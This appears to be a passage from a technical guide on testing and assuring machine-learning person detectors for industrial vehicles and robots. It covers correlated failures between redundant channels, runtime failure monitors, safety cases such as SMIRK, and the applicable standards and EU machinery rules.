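The evidence from neural networks is worse. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained image classifiers with different data, architectures and starting weights. Even the most diverse networks had errors with a correlation close to 0.60. When misses are rare, correlation is almost equivalent to $\beta$, so a second channel of this kind would catch only about 40% of the first one's misses. This correlation is far from zero, but it was measured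 on small academic image collections and may not hold for detectors that seldom fail.

Gottschalk and colleagues also tried training networks to make different errors. They could reduce the average correlation between the networks' errors to zero, but the individual networks then became less accurate.

### Why separately built detectors fail together

Two detectors can miss the same people without having a line of code in common. Suppose fog is present in 1% of encounters. Each detector misses one person in ten in fog and nobody otherwise, so each has an overall miss rate of 1 in 1,000. Even if their misses in fog are completely independent of each other, the joint miss rate is

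$$0.01 \times 0.1^2 = 0.0001$$

or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times worse than multiplying the two overall rates would suggest. Fog is hard for both, and that is enough.

Two networks trained on similar data can miss the same people. If neither training set includes people kneeling behind pallets, both networks may miss them. Buying from two suppliers helps little if both started from the same public images or the same pre-trained network.

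Sensors with different weaknesses are a better choice. If the camera missed people only in the dark and the other sensor only in fog, both would miss the same person only in dark fog. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) similarly argues that radar and cameras err in different circumstances, since bad weather affects cameras while stray metal objects affect radar. Fog, rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar (laser scanning), as the paper acknowledges. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, list weakening of the laser signal by fog and rain among lidar's vulnerabilities, and a weak enough signal means a miss. The 2017 paper therefore seems too optimistic in predicting that the camera will miss objects in such weather while the lidar reports objects that aren't there.

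Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different sensors by giving networks up to five flat views of the same three-dimensional digit. This reduced the correlation more than changing the networks did, but not enough to get the full benefit of independence.

How the designer combines the sensors also matters. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) criticises the usual practice of merging camera, radar and lidar data into a single channel, which gives redundancy without independence. Nobody can be sure that a network trained to combine all three inputs still works when one of them is bad, for example when there is mud on the camera lens. The paper instead proposes two complete channels, each able to run the vehicle safely by itself.

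### What it takes to show independence

If the channels really were independent, testing them would be cheap. For $n$ channels, a joint limit $p_{\text{tol}}$ and a permitted error $\alpha$, Gottschalk and colleagues calculate the number of clean trials each channel needs as

$$N > \frac{-\ln(\alpha/n)}{p_{\text{tol}}^{1/n}}$$

With two channels, a limit of one in a million and 95% confidence, this comes to about 3,700 encounters per channel. Even testing the channels separately takes 7,400 encounters in total, instead of 3 million.

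But the tester also needs evidence that the channels are independent. The direct way to get it is to collect encounters that the first channel missed and count how many the second missed too. If the channels are independent, the second should miss only 1 in 1,000 of these. Supporting that figure takes about 3,000 misses by the first channel, all caught by the second. Since the first channel misses only 1 encounter in 1,000, collecting them takes about 3 million encounters, as many as it would take to test the two channels together.

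It is much easier to show that two channels are *not* independent. If the second channel shares a tenth of the first channel's misses, a tester who collects 30 misses by the first has a 96% chance of finding at least one that the second shares. Collecting 30 misses takes about 30,000 encounters, or far fewer if the tester chooses conditions in which the first channel often fails.

Testers can also deliberately create a common cause of failure. Possenti and colleagues have released 94 software routines that add faults to recorded camera, lidar and radar data at four levels of severity. The routines cover hardware, weather, calibration and software faults, and combinations of these. Each routine imitates a symptom in one type of sensor, so the tester has to decide how much to degrade the lidar data for a given amount of fog in the camera image. If the two don't match, the channels may look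 more independent than they are. Testers can avoid this problem by throwing a bucket of dirty water over both sensors.

### A monitor that predicts misses

A runtime monitor is a separate function that checks the detector during operation and signals when its output shouldn't be trusted. Some monitors are simple threshold checks that a laboratory can test in the conventional way. For example, a light meter can stop the truck when the hall gets too dark, and a painted mark in the camera's view can reveal a blocked lens. These checks don't help when the detector misses someone in good light with a clean lens.

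Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tried to predict those silent failures. Their monitor compares the internal values of the YOLOv8 detector with a description of the same image produced by DINO, a general-purpose vision network. It turns each into a list of 64 numbers and measures the angle between the two lists. During training, the researchers labelled an image unsafe if the detector had missed at least one person in it, and the monitor learned to produce a wide angle for such images. In use, it rejects any image whose angle is too wide.

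They tested it on 2,693 everyday photographs from COCO, with 10,777 labelled people. They used separate images to set the monitor so that it rejected 5% of those in which the detector had found everyone, and they kept that setting for the other collections. The table gives the share of people found, first in all images and then only in those the monitor accepted.

| Images | All images | Accepted images |
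|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs | 64.3% | 84.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Average of six unfamiliar collections | 29.1% | 34.2% |

The gain is substantial on ordinary photographs. In bad weather, where a monitor would be most useful, the detector still missed 28.6% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted. The six unfamiliar collections include cartoons, sketches and tattoos, so their average is less relevant to a factory. But the paper's conclusion also reports 85% on "novel domains", which contradicts its own results.

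Zimmermann and colleagues don't report what share of unsafe images the monitor caught, but their figures set a minimum for the share of missed people. Of every 100 people in the COCO photographs, the detector found 64.3 and missed 35.7. Even if every person found was in an accepted image, the accepted images can contain at most

$$64.3 \times \frac{15.5}{84.5} \approx 11.8$$

missed people. The rejected images must therefore contain at least 23.9 of the 35.7, or two-thirds. The same calculation for bad weather guarantees only about a fifth.

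False alarms would also be a problem. At ten images a second, rejecting 5% of safe images means a false warning every two seconds on average, so the truck couldn't stop for each one. Slowing down after several warnings in a row is more realistic, but the test used single photographs, so it can't show how well that would work. The monitor also has to run a second large network on every image, and the researchers haven't measured the delay this adds.

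The monitor is hard to test for the same reasons as the detector. It is a trained network whose output doesn't correspond to a measurable quantity, and it learned from the same COCO training images. The bad-weather result shows that it accepts many images it should reject. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that unfamiliar images should trigger a warning by default, because two random lists of 64 numbers are almost always at a wide angle to each other, but an unfamiliar image doesn't produce random numbers.

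A monitor matters only when the detector misses someone, so testing it requires misses. To show that the monitor catches at least 90% of them, a developer needs 29 misses, and the monitor must catch them all. If the detector misses 1 encounter in 1,000, collecting that many takes about 29,000 encounters. Staging conditions known to cause misses is faster, but the monitor's main purpose is to catch misses in conditions nobody thought to stage.

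### Excluding the hard cases

The designer can make the truck stop in fog instead of relying on it to detect people there. In the earlier example, two channels both missed a person in 1 encounter in 10,000, always in fog. Suppose a visibility sensor halts the truck in 99 of every 100 foggy encounters, and its failures are independent of the detectors' misses. The joint miss rate then falls to one in a million. Supporting the visibility sensor's figure takes only 299 foggy encounters without a failure. The drawback is that the truck stands still whenever there is fog.

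A rule about clothing can help even more by making people easier to detect. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (Bell, 2019) describes a large driverless orchard vehicle whose risk assessment required performance level d or e, depending on how much contact it would have with untrained people. Everyone near the vehicle had to wear a vest with retroreflective strips. The vehicle's lidar gives every reflection a brightness value and reserves values above 100 for retroreflectors, so Bell could detect the vests with a simple threshold.

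He could also calculate the range. The lidar takes readings 0.8 degrees apart, and a vertical strip is about 5 centimetres wide. If half a beam on the strip is enough for a detection, the guaranteed range is

$$r = \frac{0.05}{2\tan(0.4^\circ)} \approx 3.6 \text{ metres}$$

The vehicle needs at most 1.4 metres to stop. In tests, the method detected every vest within 4 metres, and the detection rate fell beyond that range, as the formula predicts. It gave no false reports in over 20,000 lidar frames from an orchard. The vest lets a threshold sensor detect the person, although similar strips kept two cars' braking systems from detecting a dummy. The method fails if someone forgets the vest or a tree trunk hides the strips.

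Bell's camera classifier shows why he didn't want to rely on a network alone. It was 99.4% accurate on test images, but in the orchard it gave 2 detections in 300 images for the class with people present and out of the vehicle's way. He suspected that the people appeared too small or that the training images didn't match field conditions, and he recommended leaving this classifier out.

His proposed design combines several channels. The vest detector and a check for any object within a set volume are simple enough to run on a microcontroller. Neural networks process the lidar and camera data separately, on different types of processor, and a safety controller can stop the vehicle. The channels also check one another. If a network finds a person within 4 metres but the vest detector finds nothing, the vehicle stops because that person may not be wearing a vest.

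Bell also suggests using different software frameworks for different networks. This protects against a bug in one framework, but both networks could still miss a person in a posture that is absent from both sets of training images. The design is a proposal and has not been certified. Bell also recommends considering smaller vehicles, since they can do less harm when every detector fails.

### Agility's Digit and NVIDIA's Halos

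In 2026, the chip maker NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics, which combines hardware and software for safety functions. Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is building Halos into its own system for detecting people. NVIDIA says the computer includes a physically separate "safety island" with its own power and clocks, over 22,000 mechanisms for detecting faults, and self-tests of logic and memory. NVIDIA also offers a design that uses cameras mounted around the site to extend what a robot can perceive.

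If these claims hold, they cover broken parts and programs that interfere with one another. They don't cover performance insufficiencies, so a detector that misses kneeling fitters would still miss them. The site cameras could help more, because a person hidden from the robot may be visible from the ceiling. But if the robot and the site cameras use networks trained on similar images, both may miss the same people.

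There is little independent evidence on the detector. NVIDIA says the two companies will use its inspection lab to check Digit's safety software and AI components against standards, including IEC 61508 and ISO 13849, before final certification by a third party. Ynetnews' *Nvidia unveils end-to-end safety system for robotics and physical AI* reports the same plan. The lab has outside accreditation, and in Controls, Drives & Automation's *physical AI Full stack safety*, the head of the American standards body ANSI says this confirms the lab's competence and impartiality. However, the accreditation does not cover any result for Digit, and NVIDIA owns the lab and also supplies the platform.

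NVIDIA also cites assessments by the German testing organisations TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland. NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* tells readers to consult the current third-party documents for the exact configuration and scope. None of these announcements gives a miss rate for Digit's detector.

### When a stop has a cost

Most of these designs reduce misses by adding conditions that stop the machine. Suppose each of the truck's two channels causes a false trip every 10 hours, and each stop wastes two minutes. A fleet that runs 600,000 truck hours a year would have 120,000 false stops and lose 4,000 hours, or about 0.7% of its running time. A company could probably accept that. At one false trip an hour per channel, it would lose nearly 7%, and someone would start looking for a way to turn a channel off.

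Stopping only when both channels detect a person would remove most of the false trips. But the truck would then fail to stop whenever either channel missed a person. That would happen in roughly 1 encounter in 500, which is more often than with a single channel.

A false trip at least leaves a truck in a safe state. A two-legged robot may fall if it loses power while walking, and someone may be standing next to it. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this the "fail-passive gap", because machine safety standards assume that a machine without power is harmless. The robot has to stay powered and keep balancing to be safe, so its safety depends on uncertified software. Stopping too abruptly can also make it fall, and a robot with one foot in the air usually has to finish the step before stopping.

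Ding and colleagues built a 3 by 1.5 metre cell around a Unitree G1 humanoid, with a certified light curtain across the open side. The robot took 0.3 to 1 second to stop. They put the total worst-case response at about 1.1 seconds, but this appears to use the measured wireless delay. With the longest delay the system permits, their figures add up to about 1.3 seconds. In that time, a person walking at the standard speed of 1.6 m/s covers about 2 metres, which is more than the width of the cell, and the robot may be walking towards them.

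In 12 trials, the researchers cut the robot's communications in four ways, and it came to a balanced stop every time. With only 12 trials, the robot could still fall in up to about 22% of stops.

False trips are therefore a safety problem for such a robot. Suppose it has one false trip an hour, falls in 1 stop out of 10,000, and injures someone in 1 fall out of 10. It would then cause $10^{-5}$ injuries an hour, which is 100 times the limit set for the warehouse truck, even if the detector never missed a person. Lowering the detector's threshold to catch more people could make the robot more dangerous overall. Ding and colleagues suggest limiting how often the robot has to stop, keeping its walking speed within the range where it can recover its balance, and physically protecting people from a fall. They haven't yet measured how often their own cell stops the robot unnecessarily.

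## Judging whether the evidence is sufficient

An assessor deciding whether to approve a detector receives a file of requirements, data descriptions and test reports. For a laser scanner, the assessor can compare the file with a standard that lists the tests, because a committee has already worked out why those tests are enough. No committee has done this for person detectors, so the manufacturer has to supply the reasoning as well as the results, and the assessor has to check both.

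### From a list of tests to an argument

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for such cases for a British defence research agency, build them from claims, arguments and evidence. The top claim, such as "the truck is adequately safe around people on foot", is too vague to test, so the people writing the case break it down into narrower claims until measurements can support each one directly. They justify each step in writing.

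Bloomfield and colleagues also ask the authors to look for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of the claim, whereas an undercutting defeater only removes the support for it. Suppose a detector has completed 2,995 encounters without a miss. A recording of a kneeling fitter whom it never finds would rebut the claim that it finds everyone. If the volunteers in the trial also appeared in the training pictures, that would undercut the claim, because the trial would no longer show that the detector is good, even though it might be.

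AMLAS, a method published by the University of York in 2021, applies this approach to machine learning. It has six stages: defining the scope, setting requirements for the learned component, managing the data, training the model, verifying it, and deploying it in the whole system. Each stage ends in an argument, and a complete case contains 34 documents and other items.

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs in a driving simulator. They published the software, the data and the whole safety case so that anyone can check their work, but they warn that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) at Fraunhofer IKS describe an early round of development of an industrial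 system that uses three ceiling cameras to stop a robot arm when a person approaches, but not when a driverless vehicle does. The Chalmers student project, which controls a gate, is the smallest of the three cases.

### The requirement is right

The assessor should be able to trace each limit to a tolerable amount of harm, but SMIRK's limits can't be traced this way. Its detector may miss a pedestrian in at most 7% of images within 50 metres, and it must identify pedestrians with 93% accuracy within 80 metres. Borg and colleagues adapted these figures from earlier research, partly to allow comparison, and confirmed that their system could meet them. None of this shows that a car meeting the limits would be safe enough.

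A more useful SMIRK requirement is that in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the detector misses the pedestrian in no more than one image. This limits the long runs of misses that prevent a car from braking in time.

Kurzidem and colleagues start from harm but have trouble with the units. They want forceful collisions between the arm and a person to be improbable, and they translate this into performance level b, or fewer than $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures per hour. Their detector missed 1,897 of 7,532 labelled people, about 25%. They then calculate how many consecutive images the system must combine:

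$$0.2518^{\,n} < 10^{-5} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge 9$$

The left side is a probability for one group of images, and the right side is a rate per hour, so the engineer can compare them only by knowing how often people enter the area. With nine images, the left side is about $4 \times 10^{-6}$. If two people enter each hour and the system gets one group of images of each, it would miss about $8 \times 10^{-6}$ people per hour, just within the limit. With ten people an hour, the rate would be four times the limit, even if the misses were independent.

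The claim that the requirement is right fails if the derivation is missing, the units don't match, or someone relaxed the limit after seeing the results. In the development process that Kurzidem and colleagues follow, developers who can't meet a requirement renegotiate it with the other parties. That can be legitimate, for instance if a fence takes over part of the job, but the assessor should ask for every earlier version of the requirement and the reason for each change.

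### The data represent the operating domain

SMIRK's operating domain is deliberately limited to rural single-lane roads in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Borg and colleagues used eight pedestrian figures from the simulator's catalogue. They trained the detector on three, tested it during development on two others, and kept the last three for verification by engineers who had no part in developing the model. This separation is good practice because the detector can't pass by recognising figures it has already seen.

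The verification set contains 208,884 images, but they show only a woman in business clothes, a child and a construction worker. The images may be a fair sample of the simulator's small catalogue of figures, but they provide only three examples of the people on a real road.

Kurzidem and colleagues have the opposite problem because they deliberately collected difficult scenes, including people hidden behind boxes or fully covered by their clothing. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the resulting 25% miss rate doesn't estimate the rate in the factory, which could be much lower, or higher if the factory has difficult scenes that nobody thought to stage.

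The Chalmers data apparently include no strangers, although admitting a stranger is the dangerous error at the gate. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson took 1,800 images, of which 1,500 show one of three named individuals. The other 300, labelled "unknown", show things such as background, objects and noise. The researchers acknowledge that the collection doesn't represent visitors, children or contractors. Under their data requirements, 30% coverage of the possible inputs also counts as complete, which leaves most of those inputs untested.

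The assessor can look for defeaters of this claim by walking through the site with the list of test conditions. If a cleaner there wears a hooded suit and nobody in the test data does, the claim fails for that cleaner. Another defeater is overlap between training and test data, including near-identical images from the same recording session.

### The measured miss rate meets the target

The best version of the Chalmers system was right on 97.6% of its test images, averaged over five training runs. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson were measuring how well it could tell who someone was, so this figure isn't a detection rate. It is also weak evidence of how well the system identifies people, because the test set had only about 180 images and 97.6% corresponds to about four errors. Only about 30 of those images were in the "unknown" class. If all four errors were in that class, the system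 would get about one in seven of its images wrong and still score 97.6% overall.

Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson require the gate to admit at most 1% of unauthorised people. A perfect result on 30 independent images would only rule out an error rate above about 10%, and these images weren't independent, since they came from the same collection as the training images. Averaging five runs reduces the effect of chance in training but adds no new people. They acknowledge much of this and call their system a conceptual demonstration.

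For SMIRK, the assessor must check that the results are for the complete system. Its detector is paired with an anomaly detector, a second network that rejects objects unlike the training images. Without the anomaly detector, only 0.13% of five-image sequences in the verification data had two or more misses. With it, the figure was 2.3%. The written requirement allows 1%, so the complete system fails. Borg and colleagues report a pass because their results table uses a limit of 3%. They don't explain the difference, which may be an oversight, but an assessor who read only the results table would not notice it.

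Averages can also hide failures to detect a person who is just coming into view. In SMIRK's verification data, 1,031 images show a pedestrian entering or leaving at the edge of the picture, and the complete system missed the pedestrian in 22% of them. For a truck passing the end of a rack, these images would matter more than the other 200,000.

Kurzidem and colleagues state that their nine-image calculation works only if the images are statistically independent and the detector has no systematic weaknesses. They then show two such weaknesses: a person bending down to tie a shoe, and a person mostly hidden behind the box they are carrying. The second condition is therefore not met, and the calculation doesn't support the claim. A tester could instead count whole encounters, including those in which the person stays crouched for all nine images.

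### The remaining misses are controlled

Borg and colleagues added the anomaly detector to stop SMIRK from braking for objects such as cones and pyramids. It reduced false reports within 80 metres from 330 to 23. But misses within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927, or from 0.18% to 3.2% of images, which is still under the limit of 7%.

The breakdown by type of pedestrian is much less reassuring. The only man in the verification images is the construction worker. Missed detections of him rose from 54 to 2,600, which accounts for 92% of the total increase. All his additional misses were within 50 metres, where he appears in roughly 29,000 images, so the complete system missed him there about 9% of the time. The system would exceed the 7% limit if he were assessed alone, but it meets the limit when his results are averaged with those of the woman and the child. Borg and colleagues identify children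 as the most troublesome group, which is true for all distances combined but not within 50 metres.

The three figures in the training data wear casual or business clothes, so the anomaly detector may have rejected the worker because of his outfit. SMIRK also keeps ignoring any object it has rejected once, so one wrong rejection can last for the rest of an encounter. An assessor should therefore test every safeguard for the misses it causes as well as the errors it prevents.

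Tests of the whole system should reveal such interactions, but SMIRK has few such tests. Borg and colleagues chose 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians out of 2,430 possible combinations. These don't cover every pair of settings, although the paper states that they do. Six types of pedestrian and five walking directions make 30 pairs, and each encounter covers only one of them. The 25 encounters cover 21 of the 30, and the construction worker never walks straight towards the car or straight away from it.

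SMIRK braked in all 25 encounters, which counts as a pass, but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, a woman 20 metres away ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 m/s and hit her at 15.99 m/s. Full braking at 1 g would have stopped the car in about 13 metres, in which time she would have run about 5 metres. The log records no delay between the radar's trigger and the start of braking, so the time may have been lost before the trigger. The pass criterion doesn't cover the period before the trigger, and an assessor should ask about it.

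Kurzidem and colleagues rely on conventional motion detection to find people in unusual poses. But a person tying a shoe barely moves, so the safeguard is likely to fail in some of the cases they chose it for. An assessor can refute the claim that a safeguard controls the detector's remaining misses by finding a single realistic situation in which both the detector and the safeguard fail.

### Operation will be monitored

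The assessor needs to know who would notice if the detector missed a person, and how. None of the three cases provides this evidence. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and Kurzidem and colleagues exclude monitoring after deployment from their study.

The Chalmers system at first logged every recognition attempt, but it made ten or more a second, and the database grew too quickly. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson then kept only the attempts that the system classed as authorised. This is defensible for a gate, because wrongly admitting someone leaves an entry that a person can check later, but it would be useless on a warehouse truck, because the log would omit every person the detector missed completely.

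A second sensor or a sample of continuous video can fill this gap if someone has time to review it. The claim fails if the detector's own output determines what the system records, or if the plan doesn't name someone with the authority to stop the machines.

### What the rules ask in October 2026

No published standard specifies how many tests a trained person detector in a factory must pass. Manufacturers cite several documents that come close, so assessors need to know what each one can support.

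ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Under it, developers set safety requirements, collect data, choose and train a model, evaluate it and deal with its weaknesses, repeating the cycle until the evidence supports an assurance argument. Kurzidem and colleagues and the Chalmers students borrowed the specification for industrial use because they found nothing equivalent for machinery. That is sensible, but following a specification for cars doesn't establish that a product meets the rules for machinery.

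ISO/IEC TR 5469 applies across industries. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements, so a certificate of "compliance with TR 5469" would mean little. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification and can set requirements. In April 2026, Kurzidem and colleagues called it the most promising document in preparation but said nobody could use it yet. An assessor who finds TS 22440 cited should check whether the cited text is a draft.

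ISO/TR 22100-5 explains how to consider machine learning in a machine's risk assessment, but its scope excludes safety systems that use AI, including safety-related sensors. It therefore doesn't cover a person detector that stops a machine.

The EU Machinery Regulation is law and will apply from 20 January 2027. For safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", an independent organisation, called a notified body, has to take part in the assessment, so the manufacturer can't declare conformity based on its own assessment alone.

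The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". On a narrow reading, the term covers only systems that continue to change in use, which would exclude a model frozen before sale. The rules on risk assessment support this reading, because they refer to hazards from the system's intended evolution after it goes on the market. On a broad reading, the term also covers a frozen model, because its behaviour developed through training and freezing it makes it no less opaque or dependent on data. The narrow reading seems to fit the wording better, but a manufacturer should ask a notified body before relying on it.

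For a detector sold separately, the answer may make little practical difference. The Regulation also lists protective devices that detect people, whatever technology they use. Manufacturers can assess these devices themselves only if they apply harmonised standards (those officially recognised under EU law) that cover all the relevant requirements. The standards for light curtains and laser scanners don't cover complex classification, so a frozen person detector will probably need outside assessment anyway. The dispute matters more for a machine builder that develops a detector and installs it only in its own machines.

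### Can an argument replace a number?

Kurzidem and colleagues think qualitative arguments are necessary because tests can't provide enough data. They suggest adding evidence about general properties of the model, for example that very slight image noise causes no more than 0.01% new errors. Supporters of this view can also point to aviation, where regulators accept software based on evidence of how engineers developed it, because nobody could test it for a million years.

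However, a convincing argument can still be wrong, and the people who write it usually want it to succeed. In 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave reviewed the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in which 14 people died. He found that its safety case missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was already safe. SMIRK's safety case is far more careful and open, but it still contains a changed limit and an impossible coverage claim.

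There is also no accepted way to convert an argument into a probability. Bloomfield and colleagues describe calculating overall confidence from individual doubts as a research topic. They write that in many situations assessors judge qualitatively that the remaining doubts are no longer significant. Two competent assessors could therefore read the same file and disagree, with no measurement to settle the matter.

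Both sides are partly right. A count of encounters can't establish that the test site resembles the place of use, so some argument is always necessary. An argument can also justify a less strict miss rate for the detector, for example by showing that a laser scanner will stop the truck if the detector fails. But 3,000 encounters without a miss support a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, and no argument can make them evidence for 1 in a million. If the detector still has to meet 1 in a million after the engineers have allowed for every fence and scanner, and the tests support only 1 in 1,000, the assessor should refuse the claim, however well the file is written.

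### After an update or a move

A retrained detector may miss people the old one found, so its developers have to repeat the detection tests even if they changed the training data only slightly. Changes that don't involve retraining need less work.

| Change | What to repeat | What can carry over |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | All detection tests, and tests of any safeguard that uses the detector's output | The requirement and suitable recordings |
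| New chip or supporting software | A replay of all recordings, plus measurements of response time | The miss rate, if every decision and its timing stay the same |
| New camera or lens | Detection tests with new recordings | The requirement and the list of conditions |
| Lower score threshold | Tests of false trips and of the harm that stops can cause | The upper limit on misses |
| New site | The calculation of the requirement, and tests of conditions that the old site lacked | Results for conditions that match |

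Developers can easily replay old recordings through new weights, but they have to compare the results encounter by encounter. If the old and new versions each miss three people in 3,000 encounters, the totals match even if the new version misses three people whom the old one detected. The developers should examine every encounter in which only the new version missed the person.

Recordings also become weaker evidence with repeated use. If developers try ten retrained versions and release the one with the best result on the verification set, they have used that set to choose the model. They then need to test the released version on encounters they did not use to choose it.

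At a new site, people may cross the truck's path more often, which lowers the permitted miss rate per encounter. The assessor also has to compare clothing, tasks, lamps and camera positions with those in the tests. Changes at the old site, such as new workwear or lighting, can have the same effect as a move.

### Events that should reopen the case

The company should reopen the case after any confirmed miss of a whole encounter, even if nobody was hurt, including when a scanner or an alert worker prevented the accident. If the system saved the images, engineers can replay them through the same version of the detector and investigate the cause. They should then stage similar encounters. If the detector misses everyone who carries a large box, the company has to restrict that task or add protection immediately, whatever the average miss rate.

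The company should also set a limit on the number of misses before operation starts. Suppose it permits 1 miss in 1,000 encounters and the site has 500 encounters a month. A detector exactly at that limit would miss two or more in a month about 9% of the time, and three or more only about 1.4% of the time. Three misses in a month would therefore be strong evidence that the detector no longer meets its target, even if each has a different cause.

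Some events should prompt a new review of the evidence, even if the detector has not yet missed anyone. These include the detector finding people later than it did in the tests, a sudden change in the number of false trips, and an accident at another site that uses the same version. The evidence should also be reviewed if a technician has raised the score threshold or switched the detector off because the truck kept stopping.
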